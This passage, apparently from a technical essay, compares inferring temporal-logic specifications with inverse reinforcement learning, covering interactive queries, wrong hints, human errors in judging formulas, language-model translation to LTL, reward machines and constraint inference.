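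Every query also eliminates at least one group of equivalent formulas, so a class with N groups needs at most N − 1 queries after the initial sample. Some classes need that many. If the candidates are the 10,000 four-digit door codes, each trace satisfies only one of them, and a learner could get the answer "no" 9,999 times. If each query halved the candidates, 14 would be enough. Most temporal formulas overlap far more than door codes do, so a single label can remove a large share of the candidates.

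### Thirty-six goals and a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas based on common specification patterns. Twenty concerned arbitrary sequences of three propositions, which they call free traces. The other sixteen belonged to simulated environments: an office, the taxi, and two layouts in which an agent needs a key to open a door. Another program acted as the teacher and labelled each trace by evaluating the target formula on it. They did five runs for each target.

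The learner found the target in all 180 runs when it compared the hypothesis with every rival. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for free traces and 12.5 in the environments, including the initial sample. The largest targets, of size 7, took 20.9 labels, which is close to the at most 23 answers that perfect halving would need to narrow 5.1 million formulas down to one.

The theorem predicts the perfect success rate, because the simulated teacher never erred and the class always contained the target. Roy and Huang set the maximum size to one more than the target's, which a real user couldn't do without knowing the target's size. A higher limit takes much more time and memory. For the targets of size 7, raising it from 8 to 9 increased the running time from about 9 seconds to 70 and the memory to 3.4 GB.

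Stopping early was a bigger problem. In a faster version, the program checked only three rivals per round and stopped if it couldn't distinguish any of them from the hypothesis. Depending on the order of the rivals, it found the target in 64 to 100 of the 100 free runs and in 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs. On free traces, it did worst when the rivals most similar to the hypothesis came first, because these were often the same formula in different notation.

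### Wrong hints

The teacher can also give a hint in ordinary language, for example that something required is missing or that events happen in the wrong order. The learner can then rank formulas of the suggested kind first, or prune by searching only those formulas and widening the search if none fits. The results below are for the version that compares all rivals.

| Hint about the kind of formula | Free runs that found the target (of 100) | Labels | Environment runs that found the target (of 80) | Labels |
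|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16.2 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct, for ranking | 100 | 16.0 | 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct, for pruning | 100 | 14.6 | 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong, for ranking | 100 | 15.7 | 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong, for pruning | 74 | 13.7 | 43 | 8.8 |

Pruning with a wrong hint did harm because some formula of the wrong kind often fitted all the labels, so the search never widened. These runs also needed fewer labels than runs without a hint, so a user would have seen the program finish sooner and had no reason to suspect the result.

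When more specific hints, such as "every pickup must lead to a delivery", were wrong and the program used them for pruning, success on free traces fell to 58 of 100 runs. Not all of these failures matter. In one, the program returned F G a instead of G F a, but on finite traces these formulas differ only on the empty trace. On any other finite trace, both require a to hold at the last step.

### Random tests and rare errors

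Roy and Huang also checked whether random tests would expose the wrong formulas the faster version had produced. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. Test runs there averaged ten random actions, and a taxi that drives at random for ten steps will hardly ever deliver a passenger.

The wrong formulas that passed all the tests misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs. Even at that rate, 60 tests have only about an 11% chance of including a misclassified run. A low error rate on random runs doesn't make a formula safe, because a robot that plans to satisfy it could find a rare run that the formula wrongly accepts and produce it every time. Distinguishing queries are better suited to finding such errors because the program constructs the rare run directly.

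### Asking less by assuming more

An earlier tool needs fewer questions because it makes stronger assumptions about the demonstrator. In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), a user describes a task in English and demonstrates it once by steering a simulated robot. The program then generates its own examples of failure. It assumes that the user stops as soon as the task is finished, so cutting the demonstration short at any point gives an example of failure. It also assumes that the user picks up no more items than the task requires.

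The assumption about stopping would be wrong for a rule such as "stay off the lava", because if a trace avoids lava, so does every beginning of it. Gavran and colleagues therefore restrict the tool to one-off tasks that the robot can complete.

Suppose the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and demonstrates it in a world where only one red item is available. The program proposes several formulas, including "pick one item", "pick one red item" and "pick every red item". It then generates new worlds where the same behavior satisfies some formulas but not others. In one, the robot picks up a green triangle, and the user rejects this. In another, it takes only one of two red items, and the user accepts this. Changing the world lets the program separate goals that are equivalent in the original world, much as moving the walls of a maze does in reward learning.

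The test had ten tasks with five runs each. Normally the program considered five candidate formulas of size 4 or less, and it asked 2.4 questions on average.

| Version of the method | Runs that found the target (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38 |
| Without the questions, taking the top-ranked formula | 15 |
| Without the English description | 9 |
| Without the assumption that the demonstrator stops when the task is done | 16 |

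The questions more than doubled the success rate, but they could only narrow down a list of formulas already selected using the description and the assumptions. In ten of the twelve failed runs, the target formula had size 5, which was above the size limit, so no answer could have led to it. Raising the limit helped with one of the two tasks in these runs. In the other task, the robot had to get one item from each of two places in any order, but the program learned a formula that required visiting them in the order demonstrated. That formula was shorter than the correct one, which was not among the five candidates. The program found the correct formula after Gavran and colleagues added a second demonstration.

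### Questions for a reward learner

A reward learner can also ask distinguishing questions, by finding two traces that its candidate rewards rank differently and asking which one the person prefers. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping rank all complete traces from the same start identically, so the learner can treat them like equivalent formulas and skip the question.

But a reward also has to represent trade-offs. Suppose the longest detour a robot's owner would accept to keep the robot dry is somewhere between 0 and 16 steps. The learner can ask whether an eight-step detour is worth it, then ask about four or twelve steps depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Four answers narrow the limit to within one step, and ten answers to within 1/64 of a step. A finite number of answers won't give the exact value of a continuous quantity, but a small error matters only when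 two routes are almost equally good.

A formula learner that considers only "never get wet" and "getting wet is fine" needs only one label to choose between them. If the owner would accept a wet robot to save fifteen steps but not to save five, both formulas are wrong. One label won't show this, but a second might.

### People also make mistakes when they judge

Labels help with the demonstrator who forgot to dry the robot in three of ten demonstrations. Under the trace-level model, the odds were 28,000 to 1 in favour of the formula with an exception for this habit, but the demonstrator would probably reject the shortcut on seeing it. If the demonstrator always judges correctly, one rejection rules out the exception. If each judgement is independently wrong 5% of the time, each rejection multiplies the odds for the strict formula, which has no exception, by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Four rejections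 would make the odds about 5 to 1 in its favour.

The learner can now assume less about how people act, but it has to assume something about how they judge. Roy and Huang's program assumes that every label is correct, so one wrong label permanently eliminates the true goal. If the error rate is 5%, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 89%, but it requires 48 answers and works only if the errors are independent. Roy and Huang leave handling wrong labels and testing with human users to future work.

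People can repeat an error of judgement as consistently as a habit. An owner who doesn't know that damp contacts corrode will approve of the robot recharging while wet, however often someone asks. If the owner sees only the robot's position on a screen, they can't tell that it is wet and so can't object.

Answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. Someone who wants φ and answers honestly gives the same labels as someone who wants ¬φ and always gives the opposite of the honest answer. We have to assume that people answer sincerely, just as we had to assume that they act with some competence. For most people and most tasks, sincerity is the safer assumption because it doesn't require them to be good at the task.

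### Can people check the formula itself?

It would be quicker to show people the final formula and ask whether it is what they meant, but they would have to understand it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand temporal logic formulas. The project began after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and nobody in the audience noticed.

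They first had 90 students write and answer questions, and kept the questions that revealed the most misunderstandings. They then gave these to 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | 57 students: wrong answers | 29 researchers: wrong answers | 11 students thinking aloud: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
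| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These rates don't show how often people misread an ordinary formula, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. But the formulas were short, and the errors would matter in a robot. Many students thought that "a until b" is satisfied if a holds forever and b never happens. A reader who believes this would think a robot can satisfy ¬yellow U brown without ever reaching a drying tile.

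Four of the researchers' answers treated "eventually" as if it meant the first step at which something happens. One task was to write a formula for the red light being on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. The answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires only that the light goes off for good at some point, so it can flash any number of times before that.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied a task closer to checking a robot's goal. They showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team, written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the operators. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan that did would lose.

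The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. People familiar with formal methods tended to do better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

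The participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This is a serious weakness when people check learned formulas, because a formula that is too permissive also accepts many good traces. A distinguishing query avoids the problem by showing the person the bad trace. People did better on questions from Greenman and colleagues that asked whether a single trace satisfied a formula, according to a reanalysis by Siu and colleagues, although those students still had more trouble recognising violations than satisfying traces. Some of the improvement may come from having two possible answers instead of three.

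### Letting a language model translate

People can also avoid reading formulas by describing the goal in English and having a language model translate it. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested seven models on 306 requirements from Greenman's benchmark and 141 from textbooks. They told the models which propositions to use, and a model checker tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to the correct one.

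Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the answers were equivalent. The figure is low partly because only about half of the answers were valid formulas. The models did much better when they built the formula as Python code. In their discussion of this test, Danso and colleagues report just over 61% for the strongest models, but in their summary they report a best result of 72%. The most common serious error was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of the sentence.

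The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model can do. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds that translation is accurate enough for practical use after only a few examples, though some formulas still look right but mean something else. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that success falls as the formula and its automaton get larger. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), no study has yet reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The survey also warns that a program checking a plan against a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan.

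Translating a description into a formula is more useful for generating candidates than for giving a final answer. If a mistranslation only changes how the formulas are ranked, a formula that fits the labels better can still outrank the mistranslated one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues combine a language model with demonstrations in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language* and find that the description substantially reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

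Even a perfect translator needs further evidence when the English is ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues intended "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which allows the light to be on from the start. Some students reasonably took it to mean that the light must change from off to on, and wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue. A learner can find out which meaning someone intends by showing them a light that is on from the start and asking whether it fits the sentence.

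## Does the advantage of formulas survive when both methods get the same prior?

Reward learners and formula learners can both use questions, labels and English descriptions. So if formulas are easier to infer, the advantage must come from their yes-or-no form or from the restricted lists of candidates that formula learners usually search. To separate these two causes, a comparison must give both learners the same demonstrations, the same demonstrator model and equally narrow lists of candidates.

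### A specification is a reward with two values

Specification inference is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia make this precise by unrolling the environment, which means replacing each state with the whole history that led to it. The specification φ then becomes an ordinary reward that is 0 until the last step, when it is 1 if the trace is in φ and 0 if it isn't. A learner can score φ with standard maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

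The three-step corridor unrolls into 15 histories: one at the start, then two, four and eight. The strict formula, "recharge, and never while wet", pays at three of the eight ends. The reward learner multiplies each payment by a weight θ, which measures how hard the demonstrator tries. If the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, then

3e^θ / (3e^θ + 5) = 0.9,

so e^θ = 15. Stepping into the water leads to one acceptable end and three others, which together count for 15 + 3 = 18. Stepping onto the plain tile leads to two of each, which count for 30 + 2 = 32. The demonstrator therefore enters the water with probability 18/50, or 36%. The two-level formula model gives each acceptable trace a probability of 0.3 and each other trace 0.02, so it also predicts 0.3 + 3 × 0.02 = 36%.

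A reward learner with the same 930 candidates and the same demonstrator model would also have returned the drying rule, because the calculation is the same whether φ is called a reward or a formula.

The yes-or-no form does save computing time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid exponential growth in the number of histories by merging those that have the same results under every continuation. They prove that the merged structure grows only linearly with the length of the trace. In the corridor, the eight ends merge into two, "yes" and "no", but none could merge if each had a different number.

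### Four combinations

A fair test has to vary the form of the goal and the width of the class separately, and the corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose again that all four demonstrations go through the water, over the drying tile and onto the recharge tile. The four learners below all estimate the demonstrator's reliability from the data, and all judge whole traces, so they have the same memory. As before, each score is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrations' probability under the goal and their probability under random action.

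| Form of the goal | Narrow class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each trace | Candidates: "recharge" and the strict formula. The strict formula wins by 3.92 to 2.77. | Candidates: all 256 sets of traces. The set that contains only the demonstrated route wins with 8.32. |
| A number for each trace | Candidates: 1 for recharging, minus a penalty of 0, ½ or 1 for doing so while wet. Penalties of ½ and 1 tie at 3.92, and no penalty gets 2.77. | Candidates: any number for every trace. Every assignment that puts the demonstrated route first scores 8.32. |

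Both narrow learners conclude that recharging while wet is worse than recharging dry, and both wide learners memorise the route. The form of the goal affects only how much detail the demonstrations leave undetermined. They cannot distinguish a penalty of ½ from a penalty of 1, because a demonstrator who never errs shows that wet recharging is worse but not by how much.

Published comparisons don't follow this plan, because they change the memory, the candidates or the information given to the learner along with the form of the goal.

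### The robot that went into the lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue against rewards with an example on the grid where their formula learner found the drying rule. They removed the water and drying tiles and used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for "recharge and avoid lava". The reward depended on whether the robot was on lava, on a recharge tile, or wet. With a discount rate of 0.69, a robot maximising it avoided the lava and recharged. When they then removed the top-left recharge tile, the best route under the same reward went through the lava.

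A discount rate of 0.69 makes a payment lose 31% of its value with each step of delay, so long detours become almost worthless. Suppose that reaching a charger pays 1 and ends the run, and that stepping on lava costs 0.2:

| Route | Return at 0.69 | Return at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| To charger A in 5 steps, with no lava | 0.227 | 0.961 |
| To charger B in 4 steps, with lava at the second step | 0.191 | 0.772 |
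| To charger B in 10 steps, around the lava | 0.035 | 0.914 |

The robot goes to charger A whether the discount rate is 0.69 or 0.99. If someone removes charger A, the robot crosses the lava at 0.69 but goes around it at 0.99. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would also keep the robot out of the lava at 0.69. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that a different discount rate can prevent the failure but object that adjusting it by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

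Demonstrations that never touch lava can't determine how large the penalty for lava should be. When moves have certain outcomes, a larger penalty always makes the demonstrations more likely under the maximum entropy model, because it takes probability only from routes that nobody demonstrated. In the limit, the penalty would forbid lava altogether. The learned penalty is finite because the program stops early or limits the weights, and either acts as a prior.

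The formula learner in the same paper had a different job and more help:

| | Reward learner | Formula learner |
|---|---|---|
| "Recharge and avoid lava" | Had to learn it | Received it as a formula |
| The drying rule | Not part of its task | Had to learn it |
| Memory | The feature "wet" | Operators that refer to the whole past |
| Candidates | Weights on three features | 930 formulas from a grammar |
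| Time | Discounting at 0.69 | A fixed number of steps, without discounting |

The robot with the formula avoids the lava because the researchers wrote that rule themselves. They didn't test a reward learner that had the lava rule as a fixed constraint, or a formula learner that had to infer it. A large enough penalty for lava works without memory, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the reward learner's failure.

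### A reward learner with memory

Topper and colleagues came closer to a fair test by giving a reward learner memory on this recharging task, with the water and drying tiles in place. Their program searches for a reward machine, given its number of states and the possible reward values. Its prior favours transitions that give no reward and stay in the same state. With three states, the prior makes staying three times as probable as moving to any particular other state.

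The program learned from 1,000 episodes of 25 steps each by a slightly noisy expert. A robot trained on the inferred machine earned an average of 1.0 per episode, the same as the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore handle this task when it has memory and a narrow hypothesis class. But it used far more data than the five demonstrations in the formula experiment, and a matching average doesn't prove the machine contains exactly the drying rule.

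Topper and colleagues state in their abstract that their method "compares favorably" to an existing one for yes-or-no goals, but they never ran the formula learner. They judged it too slow because it first has to work out which candidates imply which others. The 930 formulas form about 430,000 pairs, while the millions of machines in their class form trillions. Their comparison therefore covers speed and the kinds of goals each method can represent, but not which method is more accurate on the same data.

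### When people write the formulas

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) reports a large advantage for its method over maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A person writes the formulas in signal temporal logic, which can measure how strongly a trace satisfies or violates a formula, for example by how far the robot stays from an obstacle. The program combines these measurements into a grade for each demonstration, ranks the demonstrations, and builds a reward that favours states on the better ones.

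| Task | Demonstrations used with the formulas | Demonstrations used by inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 3 | 70 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 5 | 150 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 4 | 150 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 5 | 800 |
| Car climbing a hill | 2–3 | 10–20 |

The reward learner needed more demonstrations than the formula-based method, even though all of its demonstrations were optimal and the formula-based method also used bad ones. Puranic and colleagues also report that the reward learner's rewards were less accurate.

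But the formulas already describe the task. On the grids, they require the robot to avoid every obstacle, reach the goal, and do so within the shortest possible time, which the program calculates from the map. The person also decides which rules depend on which others, and this order determines the rules' weights, which are about 67%, 24% and 9% for these three. During training, the program adds the measurements for the safety rules to the robot's reward and ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks one of those rules.

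The reward learner had to discover the obstacles and the goal from behaviour. A fairer test would give it the same distances as features and end its episodes at obstacles too. Training a robot with the formulas and no demonstrations would also be useful, because the formulas alone may be enough on such small grids. The reward learner also failed when the robot had to visit two goals in sequence, but it had no memory of which goal the robot had already visited. The experiment supports writing down what one knows about a task, but it doesn't test whether formulas are easier to infer.

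### Known reward, unknown prohibitions

Some methods combine a numerical reward with yes-or-no rules. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume the learner knows the reward, such as "take a short route", and has to infer what the demonstrator must not do.

Let c be the probability that someone who pursued only the known reward would happen to respect a given prohibition. Imposing the prohibition removes every trace that violates it and multiplies the probability of the remaining ones by 1/c. If N demonstrations all respect the prohibition, their log probability rises by N ln(1/c). This is the two-level score for a formula with a success rate of 1, except that c now describes reward-seeking behaviour instead of random action.

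The new baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose ten people all avoid a patch of floor that a random walker would cross 1% of the time and a person in a hurry would cross 90% of the time. "Keep off the patch" scores 10 ln(1/0.99), or about 0.1, against random action and 10 ln(1/0.1), or about 23, against the known reward.

The class still has to be narrow. Scobee and Sastry point out that with no restriction, the best answer is to forbid every state-action pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. They therefore consider only prohibitions on a single state, action or feature. Their program repeatedly adds the best one until the fit no longer improves by more than a chosen threshold.

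In a simulation on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the program inferred no false prohibitions. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the goal would rarely move that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could fit the data closely and still infer many false prohibitions.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of a space. They first learned a reward from people crossing the space when it was empty, then inferred prohibitions from the routes around the obstacle. The program found the obstacle, though not every square it covered, and added three prohibitions unrelated to it.

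Later methods also tend to forbid too much. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared four of them on grids with known prohibitions. Most learned to behave much like the expert, but in most settings they inferred more prohibitions than there were. Penalising the number of prohibitions had a limited effect.

### Restricting the rewards instead

Restricting the set of possible reward functions also narrows the prior. Skalse and Abate examine how their theorems change when both the true reward and the learner's answer must come from a restricted set. Because the restriction only removes candidates, it never adds ambiguity and can greatly reduce it. For example, if every candidate rewards just one transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping. The theorem that a changed discount rate always leaves a harmful alternative then no longer applies.

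As with formulas, this helps only if the true goal is in the set. If a set of simple rewards contains the true one with 95% probability, and the learner chooses from that set whenever it can, the learned reward will be close to the true one at least 95% of the time, provided the demonstrator model is accurate enough for the rewards in the set. The guarantee depends on how likely the set is to contain the true goal, not on whether the goals in it are yes-or-no or numerical.

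Restricting the set of rewards protects less against a wrong demonstrator model. For example, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong transition probabilities is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if its error has the same effect as a wrong value of β for every reward in the set.

Skalse and Abate prove that requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not exclude demonstrators with almost no preferences. Adding the same large shaping term to a tiny reward and to its negative can give both the required size and make them produce nearly the same behaviour, yet they still rank policies in opposite orders. Formulas have a similar problem when the demonstrator barely beats chance, because someone pursuing the formula's negation equally weakly would behave almost identically.

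### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No head-to-head test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a formula learner and a reward learner the same prior. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) extends the known-reward approach to prohibitions that need memory. It uses a genetic algorithm to find a temporal formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and the robot's earlier attempts often violate. It then trains the robot to earn the known reward while obeying that formula, and repeats the two steps.

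On four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, ILCL violated the true constraints less than other constraint learners did and earned rewards comparable to the expert's. The researchers also transferred a learned constraint to a real robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole. However, they did not compare ILCL with reward learners that had the same memory and candidates. ILCL doesn't use templates, but it does have a prior, a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the formula's size.

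### What the yes-or-no form adds

When the order of events matters, formulas owe their advantage to memory, which reward machines also have.

Exact conjunction does depend on specifications being yes-or-no. Requiring two specifications at once means taking the smaller of their values. One can do the same with numerical scores, but the result depends on their units. If a trace scores 0.6 on one task and 0.7 on another, the first score is smaller. Halving the second task's scores turns 0.7 into 0.35, which makes the second smaller, and demonstrations may not reveal which scale is right. Formulas avoid this problem because they have no units. The combined task may still be impossible, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues checked that the robot could satisfy their lava, recharge and drying rules together.

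A prohibition also keeps its meaning when the environment changes. "Avoid lava" is the same rule on every grid, even though it allows different traces, whereas a penalty of 0.2 can keep the robot out of the lava on one grid and not on another. In a similar example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned constraint and a learned penalty both reproduce the expert's behaviour, but the penalty's effect in a new environment depends on the transition probabilities and the other rewards. The evidence for a formula still depends on the original environment, because the learner uses that environment to calculate the chance rate.

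A formula, however, can't represent degrees of success or failure. Suppose the only path to a charger runs along a ledge where the robot has a 90% chance of falling into lava and being destroyed. Under the formula "recharge and never touch lava", staying at home uncharged and being destroyed count as the same failure. Staying at home is certain to fail and setting out succeeds 10% of the time, so the robot sets out. With a reward of 1 for charging and −10 for lava, setting out has an expected return of 0.1 − 9 = −8.9 and staying at home has a return of 0, so the robot stays at home.

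Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues answer a related objection by arguing that a yes-or-no goal can sometimes produce graded behaviour. A robot whose only goal is to win a race will run as fast as it can if every step carries some risk of losing. With a risk of 5% per step, it wins about 60% of the time if it needs ten steps and 36% if it needs twenty. But this works only because the robot has rivals, since its goal would not favour speed if it ran alone.

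Trade-offs are harder to recover this way. In another of Topper and colleagues' tasks, a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee. A formula that accepts either coffee gives the robot no reason to prefer the strong one, and a formula that accepts only strong coffee gives it no reason to bring weak coffee when the strong machine is broken. Their program learned a reward machine from a noisy expert who averaged 1.37, and that reward machine led the robot to earn 2.0.

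All-or-nothing goals can also slow training, since the robot often gets no reward until it has completed the whole task. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, address this by letting propositions take any value from 0 to 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "always" the lowest value along the trace, and "eventually" the highest. Agents trained on graded formulas did at least as well as those trained on yes-or-no versions, and sometimes better. This comparison isolates the form of the goal more cleanly than the inference experiments do, but the designers supplied both the formulas and the grades. A learner that had to infer the grades from behaviour would again have to work out how much better one outcome is than another.
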